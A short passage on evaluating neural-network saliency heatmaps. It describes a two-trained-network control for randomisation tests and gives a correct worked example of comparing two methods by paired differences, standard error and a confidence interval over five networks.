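They also suggest comparing the heatmaps of two trained networks as a control for randomisation tests. If these differ as much as the heatmaps of a trained and a random network, a large change after randomisation shows only that the heatmap depends on the particular weights, not that it reflects what the network learned.

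Researchers comparing two methods should run both on the same separately trained networks and take the difference in score on each. Suppose method A's score minus method B's is 3, −1, 4, 1 and 3 points on five networks. The average difference is 2 points and the standard deviation is also 2, so the standard error is 2/√5, or about 0.9. With only five networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points if the differences are roughly normal, so A's lead could be due to chance.
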